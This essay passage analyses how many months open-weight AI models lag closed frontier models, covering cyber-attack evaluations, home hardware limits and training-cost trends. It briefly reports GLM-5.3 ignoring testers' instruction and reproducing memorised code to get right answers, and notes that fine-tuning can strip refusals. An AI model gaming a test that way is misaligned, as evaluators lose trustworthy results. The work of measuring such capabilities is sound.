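On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. In the British figures, open models catch up during roughly the same period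 in which they fall slightly further back on Epoch's general index. Both results can be true because hacking is only one skill, but neither supports a confident claim about whether the overall gap is growing or shrinking.

The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, which came out later that month, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model earns credit for each stage from a known flaw to a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious stage is getting the target to run any code the attacker likes. Kimi K3 never managed this, while the strongest closed models managed it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

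Kimi K3 also fell well short of the strongest American models on "The Last Ones", reaching step 17 on average compared with their 28.5. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven out of ten. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. They called all of these findings preliminary, partly because they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on only one benchmark, ExploitBench.

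In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, and gave it only to selected defenders because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release. Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open model, in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared the two in September in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. On this measure, the open model nearly matched the closed one about four months after Anthropic announced it.

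Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with open models. But there is independent evidence that GLM-5.3 is unusually capable for an open model and that it hasn't reached the frontier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Epoch's index of hacking ability puts it where closed models were six to seven months earlier. Irregular, a security company, tested it on 13 long attack scenarios that required coordinating several dependent steps. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for an open model. Leading closed models had completed 9 out of 10 and 12 out of 12 in separate evaluations. The sets of scenarios were different sizes, so the comparison is rough, but the choice of scenarios probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

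### Why one model can have four lags

How far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier depends on the test. It was about two months behind according to DeepSeek's own results, and five months behind on UK AISI's narrow hacking tasks. On the simulated network it was more than seven months behind, because it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and hadn't been the best model at hacking in its own time. On CAISI's broader set of tests it was eight months behind.

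Some of the difference comes from who chose the tests. A developer can report the benchmarks on which its model does well, whereas CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. Developers can also train a model on tasks similar to those in a public benchmark, which raises its score without improving its other work as much. Epoch AI says open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because the developers of open models tune harder to the public ones.

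The table is consistent with this. In software engineering, DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 percentage points on the public benchmark and 34 on the private one. But tuning is probably only part of the explanation. The private test may also have been harder, and the model trailed by 39 points on the hacking challenges, which CAISI doesn't list among its held-out tests.

The measured gap also depends on the length of the tasks. In December 2025, CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 89.3% and GPT-5 scored 89.8%. On Cybench, where models use tools to work through hacking problems, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

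Small differences in reliability compound over a long task. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish about 52% of its attempts (0.98³² ≈ 0.52), while one at 95% will finish only about 19%. The two would look almost equal on a test of single steps. The example exaggerates the effect, because real models can notice some of their mistakes and try again, but it shows how a model can be close to the frontier on short questions and far behind on long projects.

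One exception is the open model GLM-5.3. KrASIA reports that it ranks second, behind Claude Fable 5, on FrontierSWE, a benchmark of difficult software engineering projects. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, had concentrated on coding, so an open model can apparently come close on long tasks when its developer makes them a priority.

Good instructions and suitable tools can also bring out abilities that a plain test setup misses. UK AISI says its results probably understate open models slightly because it made no special effort to improve either. People who download a model can keep improving its tools for years.

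Tests that give each model the same number of tokens may also overstate closed models' lead because they ignore differences in price. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so $85 would pay for about 71 DeepSeek runs. The extra runs would help a lot with a step the model completes occasionally, but not with one it can never complete.

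In the joint test of Kimi K3, the testers switched off the safeguards on the closed American models to measure their full ability. Customers use those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. For a criminal who wants to hack a company, the practical lag is therefore shorter than the measured one, because the stronger closed models may refuse to help.

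Unreleased models, by contrast, can make the gap look smaller than it is. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If Anthropic had used Claude Fable 5.1 internally for three months before selling it, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been about five months behind Anthropic when it was released, rather than two. Epoch has the same problem because it can't score a model without enough public results.

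The right comparison depends on the question. Someone worried about a misaligned model inside a laboratory, as danielms is, should compare open models with the laboratory's best internal model. Someone who hopes households could defend themselves with open models should compare those models with whatever attackers can get.

### What a number of months leaves out

A lag measures the age of the closed model that an open one has matched, but not how much closed models have improved since. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on narrow hacking tasks, matching closed models from February. But in April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever seen. The institute says its four-month figure doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. If they took a year to do so, the lag would grow by a day each day until they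 did, even though closed models had had the extra ability since April.

Measuring the difference in points avoids that problem but has others. On Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score is about 8% lower than Claude Fable 5.2's. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives their scores on another Artificial Analysis index as 47 and 65, which makes Kimi K3.1 Pro's 28% lower. Neither percentage means much, because a point on an index is not a fixed amount of ability. Artificial Analysis had also recently changed the second index, adding a measure of how often models make things up, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the new material.

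Changing the tests can be a good idea, though. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that it is a mistake to measure all historical models with one set of benchmarks, because every benchmark is a product of its era. Once the best closed models score close to 100% on a test, they have little room to improve, so open models appear to catch up even if closed models are still improving quickly on other tasks. The mathematics results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 may be an example. A new test that only frontier models can do makes open models appear to fall behind, because they start near zero.

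A different criticism is that trailing closed models often doesn't matter. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, the analyst firm RedMonk thinks the important question is whether a model is good enough for practical work. RedMonk takes the Claude and ChatGPT models of November 2025 as a rough standard and judges that open models met it by April 2026, or July at the latest.

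The same is true of harm, as Mcmurchie's point about old models implies. Kimi K3 succeeded in only one of ten runs, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, at least one of 22 attempts would succeed about 90% of the time. Ten runs are too few to establish that the true rate is 10%, and a real company might notice the failed attempts. Still, anyone deciding whether an open model is dangerous should look at what it can do as well as how it ranks.

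The lag could grow in the next year. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla estimated it at three to six months in September 2026, and that it could reach nine. Chinese developers have had more trouble renting advanced chips since the United States tightened its rules, and American companies have made distillation harder. Amazon Ergo wouldn't face the same pressures, but it was already about three months behind the Chinese leader. Nine months would still be much less time than most governments take to write a law or most companies take to replace old software.

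These measurements support a moderate version of step 1, in which open models match most of what closed models can do within two to ten months. That range includes the six months on which Alexander based his hope that people would have time to prepare for a dangerous open model. Most of these open models need far more hardware than people have at home. @IT calls Kimi K3 too large to run locally in practice.

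But that hope depends on more than a lag in ability. Even when Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Fable 5.1 on an index, it may have quite different tendencies because another company trained it in another way. Irregular found an example in GLM-5.3. In one evaluation, testers told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so to get the right answer. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes this as cheating. People can learn roughly what open models will soon be able to do by watching a closed model for six months, but somebody has to test an open model itself to find out whether it follows instructions or deceives its users.

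## What a home computer can run

A developer loses control of a model once it releases the weights, but a model that needs a rack of servers won't run on a home computer. Step 2 of the argument is about models that run on equipment people own. Epoch AI made the most careful estimate of how good those models are, by comparing frontier models with the best open models that fit on one gaming graphics card.

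### How far a gaming card trails the frontier

Epoch AI calculated that the largest model Nvidia's best gaming card could hold was 28 billion parameters (weights) for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for its successor, the RTX 5090. It then used two public rankings to find the strongest open models below those limits. On each of four measures, it fitted a straight line to the best small models' scores by release date and another to the frontier models' scores. It defined the lag as the average distance between the two lines.

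The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro and 6.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. It was 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% in July 2025, and OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024.

The three shorter lags overlap as evidence, because the index included both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro at the time. Epoch also warns that small models are more likely to be tuned to benchmarks, so their lag in ordinary use may be longer. The LM Arena figure is consistent with this, although voters also respond to style. Small models were catching up on LM Arena, gaining about 125 rating points a year while the frontier gained 80.

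These data end in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work through October 2026, includes newer studies of the largest open models but apparently no repeat of this one. The closest to an update is Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), from April. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B, which can run on a MacBook in compressed form, scored 42 on the Artificial Analysis index. GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, got the same score at its medium reasoning setting. GPT-5 also has a higher setting, so the lag behind the frontier was probably a little longer, but still within the range Epoch found.

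Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-5 had equal scores but different strengths. Qwen3.5 27B was better at tasks that require many steps of tool use, with 55 points to GPT-5's 46. It was much worse on a test that rewards correct facts and penalises invented ones, with −42 to −10. Artificial Analysis says that factual recall benefits from more parameters and that extra reasoning can't make up the difference. A small model can look facts up on the internet, but then the user loses one advantage of running it at home, which is that nobody else sees what it is doing.

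### How much memory a model needs

Memory is the main reason a home computer can't run just any open model. Epoch AI estimates the need with a simple sum:

memory = weights + working cache + overhead

The weights are the largest part. Developers often publish them at two bytes per parameter, but quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, reduces that to about 0.54 bytes at a small cost in quality. The working cache holds intermediate results for the text the model has already read or written, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. Epoch allows 6.6 GiB for the cache, enough for about 8,000 tokens, and 2 GiB of overhead for the software that runs the model. (A GiB is slightly more than a billion bytes, and a card sold as having 32 GB has 29.8 GiB.)

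The weights of a 40-billion-parameter model take 40 billion × 0.54 = 21.6 billion bytes, or about 20.1 GiB. The cache and overhead bring the total to 28.7 GiB, which just fits on an RTX 5090.

Moonshot says Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Willison, 2026). At the same rate, its weights alone take about 1,400 GiB. They would fill 48 RTX 5090s, which would cost about $240,000 at recent American prices, not including the computers needed to hold and connect the cards. Kimi K3 is open in the sense that anyone may download it, but the file is too large for nearly everyone to run at home.

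Most of the evidence that open models are only a few months behind comes from models that are too big to run on a home computer. A company, a university or a government can run them. A criminal can too by renting hardware, but rented hardware has the owner and the physical trace that Sokhansanj describes. Step 3 is therefore only partly true for the largest open models, because the developer has lost control but the hardware's owner may be able to notice what a customer is doing.

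Apple's most expensive laptops fall between a gaming card and a data centre, with 128 GB of memory that the graphics processor can use. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, the best open model that fits on one scored 10 on the Artificial Analysis index in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026, although the maximum memory never changed. The later model was DeepSeek V4 Flash, in a version that antirez had compressed to roughly two bits per weight. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, which assumes that a model with twice the score is twice as intelligent. Epoch cautions that such extreme compression tends to reduce quality, so the laptop version may score below 47. Still, all of the improvement came from better models and better compression, so a government couldn't have prevented it by restricting the sale of faster laptops.

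### Long conversations, slow answers and few copies

A model that fits in memory may still leave too little room for long text. The cache grows with the length of the text, and on Epoch AI's assumptions it reaches 15 GiB at 20,000 tokens, a length that some models now reach in a single answer. An RTX 5090 would then have room for only about 25 billion parameters instead of 40 billion.

Newer designs have eased this problem considerably. In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open model with 30 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that three out of four of its attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, cover only recent text. Its cache can therefore be as small as 1.8 GB (1.7 GiB), even at 128,000 tokens. If other models had caches this small, an RTX 5090 could hold a model with about 50 billion parameters and a conversation sixteen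 times as long as Epoch assumed.

Speed depends largely on how quickly the graphics card can read its own memory. To write each token, a model like Muse Glimmer has to read nearly all of its weights, which take up about 18 GB when compressed. Digital Trends' *Meta’s new AI model runs entirely offline* reports that it writes 74.9 tokens a second on an RTX 5090, which means reading roughly 1,350 GB a second. People can run a model that is too big for their card by keeping some of the weights in the computer's ordinary memory, but that memory is far slower, so they may wait a long time for an answer.

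Two techniques make models generate text faster. In a "mixture of experts" model, each token uses only a fraction of the weights. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 35B A3B uses about 3 billion of its 36 billion parameters at a time, so it runs quickly, but all 36 billion still take up memory. The other technique uses a small helper program to predict the next several tokens, which the main model then checks together. With such a helper, Muse Glimmer's speed rises to 233.4 tokens a second.

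The third limit is the number of copies that can run at once. One card can serve several conversations together, because each time it reads the weights it can advance all of them by a token. LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports top speeds of 236 tokens a second for one user and 1,452 for all users combined. LMSYS develops the software and tuned it for this model, so these figures reflect favorable conditions. Each conversation also needs its own cache, and an RTX 5090 has about 11 GiB left for caches after the weights and overhead. That is enough for six full-length conversations with Muse Glimmer, or more if they are shorter.

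Muse Glimmer wrote 39.5 million tokens when Artificial Analysis tested it on a recent version of its index. One copy writing 236 tokens a second would take nearly two days to produce that much, while many copies running at the card's maximum total speed would take about seven and a half hours. That speed is plenty for a person who wants a programming assistant, and for some kinds of crime, but very little for the guardian models in the balance argument.

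### The best small models of late 2026

In late November, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* ranked open models that would fit on a gaming graphics card. The scores are on the Progress Index, where Kimi K3.1 Pro has 337 and Claude Fable 5.2 has 368. The memory figures use Epoch's 0.54 bytes per parameter.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Memory for weights | Progress Index |
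|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | Nanbeige | 33 billion | 16.6 GiB | 306 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | 27 billion | 13.6 GiB | 303 |
| K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B | Institute of Foundation Models | 36 billion | 18.1 GiB | 281 |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | 30 billion | 15.1 GiB | 267 |
| K2 Horizon 7B | Institute of Foundation Models | 7 billion | 3.5 GiB | 263 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 30.7 billion | 15.4 GiB | 254 |

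The best of these trails Kimi K3.1 Pro by about as much as Kimi K3.1 Pro trails Claude Fable 5.2. In Raschka's figures, Claude Fable 5 had reached 323 by early June, so the small models were at least five and a half months behind at the end of November. The lag was probably longer, since an earlier closed model may already have passed 306.

K2 Horizon 7B may be the most surprising entry. It scored almost as well as Muse Glimmer with less than a quarter of the parameters, and its weights would fit in the memory of many ordinary laptops. If it performs as well in practice, the price of an RTX 5090 matters less than it seems to. But a model can score well on a single index and still have significant weaknesses, as Qwen3.5 did in factual knowledge.

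Qwen3.8 27B is also slow. When hosting services run it at its most thorough setting, it takes 35.5 minutes per task on the Artificial Analysis tests. Switching off its reasoning cuts that to 17.6 minutes but lowers its score from 303 to 262, below that of Muse Glimmer, which takes 4.8 minutes per task.

Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026) describes Muse Glimmer as distilled from Muse Spark, the company's closed model, and designed for "autonomous agentic tasks on consumer hardware". Distillation passed on only part of Muse Spark's ability. In August, Muse Glimmer scored 35 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, compared with 57 for Muse Spark 1.2 and 38 for Alibaba's slightly smaller Qwen3.6 27B. On realistic office work, it rated 953, below the human baseline of 1,000 and Qwen3.6 27B's 1,141. Its hallucination rate was 82%, meaning that when it couldn't answer a factual question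 correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

By late November, Muse Glimmer's score on the Intelligence Index had fallen to 6, according to *Muse Glimmer*, Artificial Analysis' regularly updated page on the model. The median for small open models was 12. The score fell because Artificial Analysis had introduced a harder version of the index in October, with two new benchmarks and three upgraded ones, so the two scores don't show a trend in the model's ability. They do suggest that a small model can score respectably on one set of tests and very poorly on a harder set.

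Ahmad Osman, an enthusiast who speaks and writes about running AI locally, expects small models to keep improving quickly. In *The Desktop Frontier* (2026), he forecasts that one RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, so that means the end of 2027 at the earliest. GLM-5.2 was about six months behind the frontier at release, so his forecast implies that a gaming card will be two years behind, twice Epoch's upper figure. Either he is being cautious, or benchmarks such as GPQA-Diamond overstate small models' abilities by about as much as Epoch feared.

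### The price of a card

When Epoch published its study, it put the price of an RTX 5090 at under $2,500. The cheapest one on sale in the United States now costs $4,999, up from $2,250 a year earlier and $1,999 at launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. In Germany, the cheapest cost more than €5,200 in September, about two and a half times the list price, according to TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026).

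A shortage of memory chips is largely responsible. AI data centres use enormous quantities of memory, and manufacturers have diverted parts to them, so spending on frontier AI is, for now, making it more expensive to keep up at home. Tom's Hardware reports that RAM prices rose by 500% in twelve months. Lower-end graphics cards have become more expensive too. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which checks the lowest price of each card in ten countries, found in early November that card prices had risen 35% in three months.

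This contradicts only the part of step 2 that relies on chips getting cheaper. Someone who bought an RTX 5090 in 2025 has been able to download several generations of better models for free. Even an older card, such as a used RTX 3090, can run Muse Glimmer, because Meta offers a version that fits in 24 GB and loses about 1% in accuracy. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) overstates access when it describes models that run on a personal computer as accessible to billions of people. The study behind that remark was about the most powerful gaming card on sale, which few households have.

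For most people, the cheapest way to use an open model is to pay a hosting service to run it. Hosting services charge $1.20 per million tokens generated by Muse Glimmer, so the price of a new RTX 5090 would buy about 4.2 billion tokens. One copy running nonstop on that card would take almost seven months to generate that many, and the electricity would cost extra. People still have good reasons to run a model themselves, including privacy and working without an internet connection, and criminals may want to avoid being monitored. But as long as hosting is this much cheaper, much of the use of open models will pass through companies that could monitor it if they chose to or if a law required it.

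## What training costs, and who can afford it

People who download a model get what its developer chose to make. Step 2 of the argument predicts that people will be able to train capable models themselves. They can already fine-tune a small open model at home, but pretraining a frontier model there is far out of reach and would take years of progress.

### What each stage costs

Researchers measure a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, which they count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, use a standard approximation:

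training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose a gaming card sustains 100 trillion (10¹⁴) operations a second, and its owner wants to train a model with 27 billion parameters. Pretraining it on 10 trillion tokens would take 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, or more than 500 years. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens, roughly a hundred novels, would take 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or four and a half hours. Fine-tuning every weight also takes more memory than running the model, so hobbyists usually add a small set of weights and train only those, leaving the original weights unchanged.

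Frontier runs are much larger. Epoch AI's largest published estimate as of September 2025 was 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, the gaming card would need 5 × 10¹² seconds, or about 158,000 years. That is an underestimate, because the model almost certainly wouldn't fit in the card's memory.

The cost of reinforcement learning is harder to estimate. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The model has to write out every attempt, so the cost depends on their number and length. LMSYS got 1,452 tokens a second from Muse Glimmer on an RTX 5090. At that speed, writing 10,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each would take 19 hours, and writing a million would take 80 days.

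Companies rarely publish what they spend on this stage. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) guesses that for the vast majority of the models studied, with Grok 4 as an exception, everything after pretraining took less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining. Scher doesn't explain the guess. Even a tenth of a company's pretraining compute would be far too much for a household. If pretraining took 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of that would take the gaming card more than 300 years.

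"Cheap local training" therefore means fine-tuning and small amounts of reinforcement learning, both of which start from a model that somebody else paid to pretrain. They can change the model's behaviour a great deal, including by removing its refusals, but most of its knowledge comes from pretraining.

A household willing to wait months could pretrain a weak model. In Mertens and colleagues' data, training Nvidia's Minitron 4B took about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would take the gaming card about 290 days. On MMLU-Pro, after a correction for lucky guesses, the model scored 18%, while OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%.

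### How long a small budget has to wait

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, modelled what happens as training gets cheaper. Costs fall because hardware does more operations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer operations to reach the same performance. Together, these improvements cut the cost of training a program to 93% accuracy at classifying the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

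Cheaper training lets people with smaller budgets reach a level of performance that only large companies could afford before (the access effect). It also lets the large companies reach a higher level for the same money (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues imagine a large developer, a smaller company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. In this scenario, the large developer gets a new capability first and the individual last, by which time the large developer has something better.

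A little algebra gives the length of the individual's wait. Suppose a capability costs *B* dollars to train today and the cost falls by a factor of *g* every year. After *t* years it costs *B* / *gᵗ*. Somebody with a budget of *b* dollars can afford it once *B* / *gᵗ* = *b*, so

*t* = ln(*B* / *b*) / ln(*g*).

GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train in 2023. A household with $10,000 could buy two RTX 5090s at recent prices, but not the computer to put them in. If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, closing this 10,000-fold gap would take about 5.1 years (ln 10,000 / ln 6), after which $10,000 would be enough to train a model comparable to GPT-4.

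The formula works for compute as well as money, so it can also say how long it would take before one gaming card could train a model as good as Grok 4 in a year. Published estimates of *g* run from about 3 to 60:

| Yearly efficiency gain | From $100 million to $10,000 | From Grok 4's compute to one card running for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 8.4 years | 10.9 years |
| 6× | 5.1 years | 6.7 years |
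| 16× | 3.3 years | 4.3 years |
| 60× | 2.2 years | 2.9 years |

The waits in the right-hand column may be slightly too long, because xAI used a lot of compute for the performance it got from Grok 4. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, GPT-5 came out about a month later and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. Starting from GPT-5 would shorten the wait at 6× from 6.7 years to 5.8.

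These figures also leave out cheaper hardware. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the long-run improvement in compute per dollar at about 1.5× a year. Including it would cut the wait for the $10,000 household from 8.4 years to 6.1 at the slowest rate, and from 2.2 to 2.0 at the fastest. But consumer hardware has recently become more expensive. The RTX 5090 more than doubled in price in a year, so a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency would have made training on a newly bought card only about a quarter cheaper.

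Five years is soon enough to matter. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, considers a scenario in which a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Rules that limit or monitor large amounts of compute would then probably fail. Nobody knows how much compute such a model would need, but if it needed as much as Grok 4 did, the right-hand column would estimate the time left.

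Some dangerous models may need far less compute to train. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP, or 12 days on the gaming card. They think similar biological tools could help somebody develop a weapon. That is a reason to worry about misuse of narrow models, which the cost of frontier training does not prevent.

Because of the performance effect, by the time a household could afford to train a model as good as today's best, developers would have better ones. With a sixfold yearly gain, the cost of training a $100 million model falls to $10,000 in 5.1 years. A developer still spending $100 million could then train a model that would have cost $1 trillion at the start. Developers are also using more compute in their largest training runs, about 4× more each year according to *From AGI to ASI* and 5× according to the *International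 AI Safety Report 2026*. If that compute keeps growing at 4× a year while the household's budget and hardware stay the same, each year's frontier will take about nine months longer to reach the household than the previous year's did.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute rather than to better methods. The exact share is doubtful because they relied on a website's estimates for closed models, including about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5, eight times Epoch's figure for Grok 4. But compute remained the main cause of progress at the frontier when they left those estimates out.

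A large developer's lead would matter less if model performance reached a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more on one gains almost nothing and everybody has caught up. The lead also matters less where attack is easier than defence. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, describe the time between a large developer's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to others as a "critical period" for building defences. On the figures above, that period lasts years if people have to train their own models, but it is much shorter if somebody publishes the weights.

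### Where the efficiency estimates come from

The wait depends heavily on *g*, and researchers' estimates of it differ by a factor of twenty. The 3× rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they looked at 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7× a year. The estimate covers only pretraining, so it misses any gains from better reinforcement learning.

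Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the 6× rate. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks into a single measure of capability, *C*, and related it to training compute, *F*:

*C* = *k* ln(*F*) + *b*

*k* measures how much a model improves with extra compute, and *b* measures the quality of its methods and data. They estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average *k* was 0.168. They then calculated *b* for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. That yearly rise improves models as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

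The weak point is *k*, which is estimated from twelve models. Estimating it from one Llama generation at a time puts the rate of improvement at 5×, 4× or 20× a year. If compute helps less than the average suggests, better methods must account for more of the progress, so the estimate of *g* rises. After also allowing for statistical error, Ho and colleagues could say only that the true rate was between 1×, which would mean no improvement, and 50×.

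Scher used a simpler method on models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. On the median line, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year. In an average weighted toward the levels Scher trusted most, it fell by a factor of about 60 a year.

The lines' slopes ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year. The steepest line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic reached the same level with roughly a tenth as much. As Scher says, nobody invented methods in that week that cut compute tenfold. Dropping Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, another model that used a lot of compute, lowered the weighted average to 44× and left the median at 16×. Scher's overall guess is 20×, with an 80% chance that the true figure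 is between 2× and 200×.

The higher rates arise partly because Scher measured how cheaply anyone could repeat what another developer had already done. A developer who follows knows that the goal is reachable and can train on a stronger model's output, which is called distillation. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models, but developers often don't disclose distillation. Many of Scher's recent models also reason at length before answering, which raises their scores through more compute per answer instead of more training. One commenter added that later models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks. The cost of catching up is the right measure for someone who wants to train at home, but the fast rates apply only while other developers keep reaching each level of performance first.

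An Epoch AI researcher reviewing this evidence in the organization's newsletter makes a rough guess of 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. At 10×, the household with $10,000 would have to wait four years. The wait would be about 13 years at 2× and 2.4 years at 50×.

Falling prices for using models suggest a rate near the bottom of that range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, cites an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that the efficiency of open models improves by about 3× a year, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. This is weaker evidence about training because it concerns the cost of running models.

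The formula also assumes that a better method saves everyone the same proportion of compute, but some methods save large developers more. Epoch AI's newsletter describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in runs of about 10¹⁵ FLOP and by a factor of 26 in runs thirty times larger. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by the MIT group behind the experiment, says innovations that save more at larger scale account for most of the last decade's gains in pretraining efficiency.

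*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from training small language models. Combining methods that help at every scale reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.5, but methods designed for large models made the small ones worse. If that pattern holds, a household gains less from each year's research than a large company does, and it will wait longer than the table suggests. Both groups used tiny models, though, and the MIT group had to extrapolate from at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to 10²³.

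Mertens and colleagues offer some evidence on the other side. They found the largest efficiency gains in small models. In their data, which end in March 2025, the compute major developers needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell by a factor of 50, or about 8,000 when small developers are included. But 15% is a low score, and counts of a small model's compute usually leave out any larger model that helped train it.

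### Why the lag is months and not years

Even with a 60-fold yearly gain, a household with $10,000 would be more than two years behind a company with $100 million. In tests, the best open models are only months behind the best closed ones. By the same formula, a lag of *t* years corresponds to a budget ratio of *gᵗ*. For a four-month lag, a sixfold yearly gain gives a ratio of 6^(1/3), or about 1.8, and a 60-fold gain gives about 3.9. A developer four months behind the leader would be spending between a quarter and a little over half as much as the leader, assuming its methods were equally good.

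DeepSeek-V3 shows how much good methods can reduce the cost of training. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that its final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was no better, took 30.84 million on more powerful chips. At $2 an hour, DeepSeek's run would have cost about $5.6 million, excluding salaries, research and failed experiments. That is cheap for a company, but still 560 times the household's $10,000. If the cost fell sixfold each year, closing that gap would take three and a half years.

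Open models are close to the frontier mainly because well-funded developers train them and then give them away. Pilz and colleagues treat this as a way past the cost barrier, since anyone can download a model on the day of its release, years before they could afford to train it. Step 1 of the argument therefore depends on a few rich developers continuing to publish their models, not on the strong form of step 2. If they all stopped, people could keep and fine-tune the models they had, but they would have to wait years before they could pretrain better ones at home.

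### Copying a stronger model

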